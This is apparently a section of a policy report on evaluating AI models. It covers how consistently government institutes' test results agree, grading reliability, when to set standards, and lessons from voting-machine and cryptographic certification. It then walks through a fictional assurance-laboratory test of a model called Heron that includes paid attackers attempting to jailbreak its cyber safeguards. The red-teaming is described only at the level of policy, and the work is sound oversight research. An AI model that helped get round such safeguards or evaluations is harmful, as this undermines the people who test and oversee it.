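The exemption for safer models shouldn't help a developer with a record-breaking model, because the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks can be at most negligibly higher than the older model's. The exemption for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator is more worrying, because it lifts the duty where evaluators are scarcest. Few organisations, for example, could run a persuasion experiment with thousands of people at short notice. The developer also judges who is qualified, within the code's criteria. A regulator could keep a public list of evaluators with free capacity, so that a developer couldn't easily report that it had found nobody.

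Signatories also define their own levels of acceptable risk, so the code does not provide common thresholds. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, the international network of government AI institutes, notes that the code's third appendix requires evaluations to be internally valid and reproducible, with results that hold outside the test. NAAIMES's members are nine countries and the European Union.

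### Would two laboratories get the same result?

In other fields, measurement scientists split the disagreement between laboratories into two parts:

*s*ᴿ² = *s*ʳ² + *s*ᴸ²

Here *s*ʳ is the spread when one laboratory repeats its own test, *s*ᴸ is the spread caused by differences between laboratories, and *s*ᴿ is the total. The margin of error in a system card usually covers only *s*ʳ. Measuring *s*ᴸ requires several laboratories to run the same test on the same model.

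The network has done this once with published scores for each institute. In autumn 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as NAAIMES was then called, reported these results:

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, first attempt | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
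| School mathematics, after correction | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The mathematics scores differed because the institutes' programs extracted answers from the model's text differently and cut off its reasoning at different lengths. After the teams shared their code and logs, the standard deviation across the three fell from 3.4 points to 0.9. The set-up caused more than half of the errors that Singapore had originally counted.

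The teams deliberately used different prompts for reading comprehension. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining the instructions. The three scores had a standard deviation of 4.7 points, although the British and American teams gave margins of only 0.4 and 0.3. With a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed in the United States and failed in Britain and Singapore. Three laboratories can give only a rough estimate of *s*ᴸ, but here it was clearly much larger than the stated uncertainty.

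These were easy tests of an old model. The American and British institutes have also worked together on testing stronger models, but they did not measure how closely their results agree. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes their 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as "separate but complementary". Their assessment of Kimi K3 produced one shared set of results.

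In July 2025 Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two sets of capture-the-flag cybersecurity tasks, one of 40 and one of 79. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the full report on the exercise, describes a shared baseline of ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt and the same tools. Each institute then varied some settings. The published analysis compares models and settings rather than institutes, so it can't show how closely the three institutes' results agreed.

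Changing the prompt or removing one tool did not significantly affect success. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's choices more random, lowered the success rate of one of the two models. The full report identifies that model as Model E, but UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, identifies it as Model F.

The exercise also showed that agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. The instructions for one task were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", and this error caused four of ten attempts to fail. Two laboratories using the faulty task would probably have agreed on a score that was too low. Signs of faults in the test environment appeared in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's.

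Water laboratories guard against such errors by measuring a sample whose lead content they already know. A cyber laboratory could do the same by running a fixed open-weight model on a few reference tasks that experts have confirmed are solvable. If the model's score is far from the agreed value, the laboratory should fix its set-up before testing anything new. Shared code also helps, and the institutes in the July exercise used CAISI's public version of one of the task sets.

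Even identical set-ups can give different verdicts when there are few runs. If the threshold is at least three successes in ten attempts on a cyber range, two laboratories running ten attempts each on a model that succeeds 30% of the time would disagree 47% of the time, by chance alone, about whether it had crossed the threshold. For a model that succeeds 60% of the time, they would disagree only about 2% of the time. A single verdict from ten runs is therefore fairly reliable for a model far above the threshold, but close to worthless for one near it.

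In an election test, two laboratories would find it easier to ask the same questions than to agree on how to grade the answers. In a cyber test, a computer can check whether a model has found the flag, but a person or another model has to decide whether an answer about mail ballots is incomplete. In the June 2026 test of six chatbots, 12% of the English answers to ordinary questions were wrong or outdated and another 16% were incomplete. A laboratory that counted only the first group as bad could report 12%, and one that counted both could report 28%, even if they agreed on all the facts.

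The network found something similar when it tested safeguards in ten languages in early 2025. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that graders interpreted answers differently, even within one language, although members had detailed guides and had discussed the criteria thoroughly. Using AI graders doesn't solve this. In the July 2025 exercise, two AI graders disagreed with human ones about 23% and 28% of the time on whether agents had behaved safely. None of the network's three exercises covered elections, though an official answer key should make questions about voting easier to grade.

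A common measure of agreement between graders is Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two laboratories grade the same 200 chatbot answers, each accepts 70% of them, and they agree on 84%. Chance alone would produce 58% agreement (0.7² + 0.3²), so *κ* is 0.26 / 0.42, or about 0.62. That is respectable, but the laboratories would still grade about one answer in six differently.

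Both laboratories should grade the same saved batch of answers. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether their results differed because of grading or because the chatbot or the law had changed between their tests. In a separate test, they should ask the same product the same questions on the same day and compare the answers.

NAAIMES makes much the same distinction in its July 2026 guidance. It says that scoring should always be the same across models, but that prompts may need to differ if the aim is to find the most a model can do. This is sensible, but it means that fully standardising a capability test would make it worse. Two laboratories that each try to get the most out of a model will use different methods, and the higher score is probably closer to the model's true capability if the model didn't cheat in either test.

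The guidance mainly covers automated tests with fixed or open-ended questions. It excludes safeguard tests and human uplift studies, and leaves most problems in testing agents to other documents. It could therefore help a laboratory test models on questions about voting, but would help much less with cyber ranges or persuasion experiments. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will turn to agents next.

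### Too early or too late

One argument for waiting to set standards is that good testing practice quickly goes out of date. The July 2025 exercise found that doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million gained almost nothing, though the institutes warned that this might not hold for stronger models. Within a year, the British institute was testing models that were still improving at 100 million tokens. A standard that had fixed the limit at 2.5 million would have made those models look much safer than they were. Formal standards often take around three years to develop. The hardest British cyber range took five months to build and soon lost most of its ability to distinguish between the best models.

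The Business Software Alliance raised a related objection to California's licensing law, arguing that official approval could entrench immature methods. An outdated standard is also harder to replace than an informal practice, because contracts and laws come to refer to it.

But waiting has already made test results harder to reproduce and compare. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) found that 98% of 5,079 published results on MMLU-Pro, a popular benchmark, lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) counted 31 reporting formats across 2,273 benchmarks and traced some conflicting scores for the same model to different test software. If Illinois's first audits begin in 2028 without shared methods, each auditor will use its own, and developers will be able to pick the auditor whose method suits them.

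NIST acknowledges both dangers and says that people keep asking it for standards that are quick but rigorous. Its progress has been slow. It announced the zero drafts in March 2025 and published the outline on testing that July, but a year later it had released nothing beyond the outline.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. A rule that testers must report the token limit, the number of attempts and the model version will not become wrong when models improve, and it would have made most of the 5,079 results more useful. The same goes for rules on stating uncertainty and taking part in comparison exercises. Standards bodies could settle these points now. The token limit itself, the list of tasks and the pass mark go out of date, so they belong in a separate, dated annex that experts can replace in weeks without reopening the whole standard. Someone would still have to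 choose those experts, and developers would have a strong interest in the choice.

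## How an assurance laboratory could work

An assurance laboratory could draw on the experience of private laboratories that already test voting machines and security products under government oversight. Both systems have existed long enough that a new laboratory could also learn from their failures.

### Voting machines

The US Congress created the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) in 2002 to write standards for voting machines, accredit the laboratories that test them and certify the machines that pass. NIST evaluates the laboratories first and recommends the competent ones. The manufacturer chooses a laboratory and pays it directly, according to Route Fifty's *Lab certifying voting equipment failed to meet requirements* (2008). Federal certification is voluntary, but most states require it or something close to it. VotingWorks, which makes open-source voting machines, could offer them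 in only a few states until the EAC certified them in September 2026, according to Stella's *Despite Trump’s efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency* (2026).

The Election Assistance Commission's *Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026) tries to keep laboratories independent of the manufacturers that pay them:

- The fee can't depend on the result.
- A laboratory can't test a system that it recently helped to develop.
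- The manufacturer can't switch laboratories during testing, and can handle the machine only while laboratory staff watch.
- The laboratory sends its test plan and report directly to the EAC, which publishes the report.

After the tests, the laboratory rebuilds the software in a secure environment. The manufacturer supplies tools that let election officials check whether their machines run the certified version, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *How Does a Voting System Get Certified by the EAC?*.

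Certification takes a long time. Hart InterCivic applied for certification of its Verity Vanguard 1.0 system in March 2024 and received it almost 16 months later. An update, Verity Vanguard 1.1 (Election Assistance Commission, 2026), took 46 weeks. More than half of that time passed before the test plan was final. The EAC accepted the application after 15 weeks, and the laboratory then revised its plan three times in response to the EAC's comments (Santos, 2026, *Hart InterCivic Verity Vanguard 1.1 EAC Modification Test Plan v4.0*).

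The best-known failure is Ciber, once the largest tester of American voting-machine software. The EAC began to review laboratories in July 2006 and found that Ciber wasn't following its own quality-control procedures and couldn't document that it had run all the required tests. The EAC barred Ciber from approving new machines, but Americans voted in the November election without knowing about the problem. Drew reported it months after the ban, in *U.S. Bars Lab From Testing Electronic Voting* (2007).

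The EAC told Ciber to develop standard tests and stop relying on test plans suggested by manufacturers. In January 2007, some of Ciber's answers still read "TBD" (Wilkey, 2007, *Approval to Terminate the Review of CIBER’s application*). In June, Wilkey, the EAC's executive director, recommended that the commissioners end the review. By then, two Ciber employees had joined Wyle, a competing laboratory. Ciber maintained that its tests had been sound and only its paperwork had fallen short. The EAC didn't investigate whether Ciber's weaknesses had caused problems with particular machines, so the public never found out. Ciber gained full accreditation in 2008.

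The EAC has had no commissioners since July 2026, when President Trump dismissed two of the remaining three and the third resigned, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump cleans house at the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission* (2026). Its staff can still certify machines, but nobody can change the standards. A laboratory's accreditation lasts until the commissioners vote to revoke it, as SLI Compliance's *Certificate of Accreditation* from the Election Assistance Commission (2025) states. If a laboratory failed this winter as Ciber did, the staff might be able to suspend it, but nobody could revoke its accreditation.

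### Security chips and encryption software

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of products that encrypt data and protect the keys. Common Criteria is an international scheme for security products more broadly, with assurance levels from 1 to 7 that show how thoroughly a laboratory examined the product. In both, the vendor pays an accredited laboratory to run the tests, and a government body reviews the laboratory's report and decides whether to issue a certificate. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that a FIPS 140 validation can easily cost more than $200,000 and takes 18 to 30 months.

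Much of that time is waiting. Lawlor (2025) counted 236 modules in NIST's process in September 2025 and seven validations in the previous two months, a rate at which NIST would have needed more than five years to clear the list. He estimated that about 15 people worked on the whole programme. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) shows 244 modules in July 2026, but NIST's *Modules In Process List* was down to 181 by 30 November. Only 13 of the 172 modules named there were still waiting for a review to begin, so the queue has shortened considerably. Reviews still take months. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) announced a module as submitted on 19 May, and it was still in the comment stage at the end of November.

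The failure here is a flaw called ROCA, which researchers published in 2017. An RSA key is the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can break it. A software library in Infineon's chips used a shortcut that made every prime fit the pattern

*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*),

where *M* is a fixed, public number. The pattern leaves an attacker with far fewer possibilities to search. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* puts the average effort for a 2048-bit key at about 50 years on one processor, or a month on 600. CRoCS's *ROCA*, the discoverers' own page, says the flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified under both FIPS 140 and Common Criteria, some at level 5 or above.

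The EAC suspected Ciber of skipping tests, but nobody seems to have accused these laboratories of that. They presumably checked everything on their lists, which didn't include the pattern.

### What carries over to AI models

The EAC's rules on fees, development work and changing laboratories would suit AI testing with almost no changes, as would its practice of certifying one exact version. But its process would be too slow. Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 after ten weeks, and at that rate four newer versions could come out during a 46-week test.

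An AI assurance laboratory could save much of that time by agreeing on a standing test plan for each kind of claim before any model arrives. Only the configuration, dates and sample would need approval. AI testing should also avoid the bottleneck at NIST, where the same small group of reviewers must review every FIPS 140 report, even when private laboratories hire more people to meet demand. A public overseer could instead let AI laboratories publish reports on their own responsibility, then repeat part of the testing for some reports chosen at random.

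The EAC's quick route for small changes would only partly work for AI models. In January 2026, the EAC approved a change to Hart's documentation (Election Assistance Commission, 2026) based on a laboratory's analysis. The change made clerical corrections, so its effects were easy to predict. But nobody can reliably predict how a model's answers will change by inspecting its new weights, so even a small update needs some testing.

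Voting machine standards are harder to transfer to AI. The EAC adopted its current standard in February 2021 and did not certify the first machine to it until July 2025. A cyber test from early 2021 would be useless for today's models. Voting machines should also count the same ballots the same way every time, whereas a chatbot can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. An AI laboratory therefore has to report rates with margins of error.

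### Three forms of laboratory

A government could test models itself, pay a research centre to do it, or accredit private firms and oversee them.

| | Access | Speed | Secrecy | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | By agreement, with official pressure in the background | Can start at once, but has a fixed staff | Can use classified knowledge, and can also hide its results | Strong towards developers, weak towards politicians |
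| Publicly funded research centre | Through its government sponsor | Needs a sponsor's order for new work | Cleared staff and secure buildings | Strong towards developers, partial towards the sponsor |
| Accredited private firms under a public overseer | By contract, unless a law grants it | Several firms can work at once, but the overseer can become a bottleneck | Few cleared staff, and more places for a leak | Stronger towards politicians; depends on who chooses and pays the firm |

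The research centre looks best for testing whether an unprotected model can carry out attacks, because the tests may use classified methods and the laboratory has to guard a dangerous version of the model. Private firms are the better choice for testing voting information, where the answers are public, because they aren't accountable to a candidate.

Using private firms doesn't remove politics altogether, because somebody has to appoint their overseer. In 2025 a presidential order told the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) to amend its standards and rescind all certifications based on earlier ones, according to the text quoted in States United's *State EOs and AGs VVSG Public Comment* (2025). Votebeat (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled against the demand for new standards in January 2026. Six months later, the EAC had no commissioners. The independence of an overseer with members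 from both parties therefore depends on how well the law protects them from dismissal. The EAC had also lacked a quorum for about four years from December 2010 and for most of a year from March 2018, according to Congressional Research Service (2026) figures. Giving the power to update test plans to a technical committee that can keep working when seats are empty would help.

### A fictional test: intake and plan

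In this example, the model, the results and all costs without a named source are invented. A developer plans to release a model called Heron on day 30, ten weeks before a US national election on day 100. On day 1, a Monday, the developer files two claims with the overseer: "Heron gives voters accurate information" and "Heron's safeguards prevent cyberattacks."

The overseer draws an accredited private laboratory from its list and pays it from a fund to which all large developers contribute. The laboratory checks that none of the staff involved has a financial interest in the developer. It then asks the developer to restate the claims in a form that a test could refute. The cyber claim has to become two, because blocking obvious requests and resisting skilled attackers need different tests:

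- *Voting information.* In the consumer app, at most 1% of answers to ordinary questions about how, when and where to vote contain an error that could cost someone their vote.
- *Blocking.* The safeguards stop at least 99% of undisguised requests for help with a cyberattack.
- *Resistance.* Ten experienced attackers with $50,000 of usage can't get a working attack program from Heron in ten working days.

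If the developer refuses to be this specific, the laboratory reports that the original claims were too vague to test.

To confirm the model's identity, the laboratory gets hashes of the whole configuration from the developer and checks the interface every day for changes. After the release, the laboratory repeats part of the test through ordinary accounts that the developer can't recognise.

By day 5 the overseer has approved the plan and published its hash, so neither side can change the rules after seeing results. The plan sets how many failures decide each claim. A run of 300 trials with no failures would be enough to support the 1% limit, but a product that fails only 0.5% of the time would achieve this just 22% of the time. The laboratory therefore uses 3,000 trials for each of the two percentage claims. A product with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would average 30 failures, with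 a less than 5% chance of 20 or fewer and a less than 5% chance of 40 or more. So the claim holds with 20 failures or fewer and fails with 40 or more, and the laboratory can't decide if the number is between 21 and 39. A product with a true rate of 0.5% would pass about 92% of the time.

These limits are valid only if failures are independent, so the laboratory asks 60 different voting questions for each of 50 states and reports how many errors share a cause.

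### Thirty days of testing

| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Intake, conflict-of-interest checks, restating the claims |
| 4–5 | Identity checks and approval of the plan |
| 8–19 | Voting questions, blocking test and ten working days of attacks |
| 15–22 | Grading |
| 22–26 | The developer's objections, independent review and drafting |
| 29–30 | Final redactions and publication |

The laboratory can finish the voting test in this time only if the answer key already exists. A key with 120 questions for every state, enough for a test and one retest, has 6,000 entries. Writing the entries at 20 minutes each takes 250 working days. The laboratory would have to start writing them long before the campaign and keep them current.

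The cyber tests need isolation, even though Heron's safeguards are on. The attackers' computers can reach only the developer's interface. The attackers carry any program that Heron writes to a separate practice network, where they run it against targets with known flaws. Every target has an address ending in ".test", which is reserved for testing, so nobody can register it on the public internet. This protects outsiders if the isolation fails, as it did at Irregular. The developer also switches off Heron's web access for these accounts. The report has to mention this, because the public version will have web access.

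At the end of the sixth day of attacks, the developer installs a new cyber classifier that blocks fewer harmless requests. The developer reports the change, as the rules require, though the daily checks would have caught it anyway. The laboratory repeats the blocking test in a day because a program can send the 3,000 requests, but it doesn't have time before the release to repeat six days of attacks by ten people.

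Graders flag 61 of the 3,000 voting answers as errors that could cost a vote. The developer disputes 17. Two election lawyers with different party affiliations review these without knowing which model wrote the answers, and a retired judge settles any disagreements. The reviewers accept nine objections, which leaves 52 errors. In one of the nine, a court changed a deadline two days after Heron had correctly stated the old one. Even if the reviewers had accepted all 17, 44 errors would have remained, and the claim would still have failed.

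The costs below assume $1,200 a day for staff and $2,500 for attackers, including overheads.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grading the voting answers | Two graders, five minutes per answer each | $75,000 |
| Other staff | 130 days for security, statistics, identity checks, disputes and the report | $156,000 |
| Attackers | Ten people for ten days | $250,000 |
| Use of the model | The budget in the claim | $50,000 |
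| Answer key | A tenth of $300,000, shared by ten models | $30,000 |
| Total | | $561,000 |

A month-long test needs ten attackers and about nine laboratory staff. Twenty such tests a year would cost about $11 million, slightly more than CAISI's whole budget. Each test would cost about $550,000, near the top of the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an audit at their lowest assurance level, though that audit involves different work.

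### Three results and who acts on them

The public part of the report gives no overall grade. On blocking, where the claim held, it says:

> Heron's safeguards stopped at least 99% of undisguised requests for help with cyberattacks, letting through 6 of 3,000. They also blocked 31 of 1,000 harmless requests. The test did not include disguised requests.

On voting information, where the claim failed:

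> Of Heron's 3,000 answers, 52 (1.7%) could have caused someone to lose their vote. The developer had claimed a rate of at most 1%. Most of the errors were wrong registration deadlines for states that changed their rules this year.

And on resistance:

> The laboratory could not determine whether this claim was true. No attacker obtained a working program, but the developer changed the safeguards after six days, so the version now planned for release has faced only four of the ten days of attacks.

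The laboratory has no power to stop the release. After Heron fails the voting test, the developer can make it send voters to their state's official website until the errors are fixed. State election officials get the list of wrong answers on the same day, so they can warn voters about the deadlines Heron got wrong. If the developer kept advertising the claim that failed, a state attorney general could treat that as deceptive.

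For the undecided claim, the developer can keep the new classifier and accept six more days of attacks, or restore the old one and accept four. Meanwhile, it might limit cyber work to customers whose identity it has checked. The developer, the overseer and the national cyber defence agency receive the restricted part of the report, which describes the methods that came closest to working. The agency can use those descriptions, though it can do little with the "undecided" result alone. The public part includes a hash of the restricted part, and the laboratory publishes the methods once they no longer work.

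On day 40 the developer submits a version that relies on official state websites for voting questions. The laboratory tests this version on the 3,000 questions it had held back, in case the developer fixed only the errors it was shown. This time the laboratory finds 14 errors, and the claim holds. It publishes the result on day 54, which is 46 days before the election and at least two weeks before registration closes in any state. It then asks a smaller set of deadline questions every day until the polls close.

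The overseer should publish every attempt. A product with a true error rate of exactly 1% has about a 3% chance of passing each time, but a developer that could try ten times and show only its best result would get a pass about 30% of the time. The EAC usefully requires a manufacturer that abandons a test to return to the same laboratory.

Heron's failure also shows a weakness in testing only what developers claim. In the IFPG study before the 2026 midterms, 5.9% of chatbots' answers could have misled a voter. Heron, at 1.7%, would probably be better than most of those chatbots, yet it would have a failure on its record and a competitor that had claimed nothing would not. The laboratory should therefore put the same voting questions to every widely used chatbot.

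### False reassurance

The most serious objection to such a laboratory is that people will trust its good results too much. Suppose 20 of every 100 products have a serious flaw and the tests find half of them. Ninety products pass, and ten of those, or 11%, still have the flaw. That is a useful reduction from 20%. But if people then give these products twice as much sensitive work, the expected harm is slightly higher than without any test.

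Disclaimers probably don't help much. The Election Assistance Commission's *Hart Verity Vanguard 1.0 EAC Certificate Scope of Conformance* (2025) says that the certificate is not an endorsement and gives no warranty. But the commission's 2025 announcement of that certificate says that nearly 93% of states, territories and the District of Columbia require testing and certification of voting systems. Where this is required, an official who buys a certified machine has met a legal requirement despite the disclaimer.

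An AI assurance laboratory can limit the damage by not issuing anything that looks like a certificate. It can state the test's main gap beside the result, as in the statement about disguised requests, and give every result an expiry date. A developer that quotes a result in advertising should have to quote the gap too. The overseer should also announce a laboratory's suspension the day it happens and mark that laboratory's earlier reports as unconfirmed, neither of which the EAC did promptly with Ciber.

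None of this would have prevented ROCA, a flaw that outside researchers found because they could study the keys the chips produced. A laboratory should therefore pay outsiders who prove its results wrong, and developers shouldn't use a favourable report to justify restricting independent research.

### Delay, leaks and staff

Most of the laboratory's work can overlap with the developer's own final tests if it starts when the model is nearly finished, which may ease developers' concerns that even 30 days is too long. The schedule also has to bind the laboratory, so that a slow one can't hold up a release. If it isn't ready on day 30, it should publish the results it has and list the claims it didn't test. Developers should be able to make urgent fixes to safeguards without waiting for approval. These rules can leave a result undecided, as happened with Heron.

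When a deadline binds only the vendors, they can be left waiting for validation, as the FIPS 140 queue shows. By February 2024, only 19 modules had completed the newer version of the process since it opened in 2022, and NIST began to offer provisional validations, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. A provisional validation is better than an indefinite wait, but it may reassure people before the checks are finished.

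The risk of leaks depends on the claim being tested. For Heron, the laboratory never holds the weights or a version without safeguards. The worst it could leak is a nearly successful jailbreak, the unused questions or news of a failed result, which somebody could use to trade shares. It can limit access to each of these to a few named people. Testing a claim that the model's cyber capabilities are below a threshold requires a version with reduced safeguards, so the laboratory should pass such a claim to a research centre with a secure building, even if that takes longer.

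The shortage of skilled staff is partly a problem of timing. Twenty tests a year like Heron's would take about 5,850 working days, including the attackers' time, which is the work of roughly 27 full-time people. A country can find that many, but launches can coincide, and testing three models at once would take almost 60 people. The overseer could ask developers to book their tests in advance, and reserve the ten-day attack for models clearly more capable than their predecessors. County election staff and law students could grade most of the voting answers after some training.

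People skilled enough to test a frontier model's safeguards by attacking them are scarce, and developers want to hire them too. Voting-machine testing has never solved this problem. *Voting Systems Under Test* (Election Assistance Commission [EAC], 2026) lists eight systems divided between just two laboratories. The EAC treats a tester who is negotiating for a job with a manufacturer as having a financial interest in that company. An AI assurance laboratory could adopt the same rule, but it would also have to pay its testers enough to keep them.
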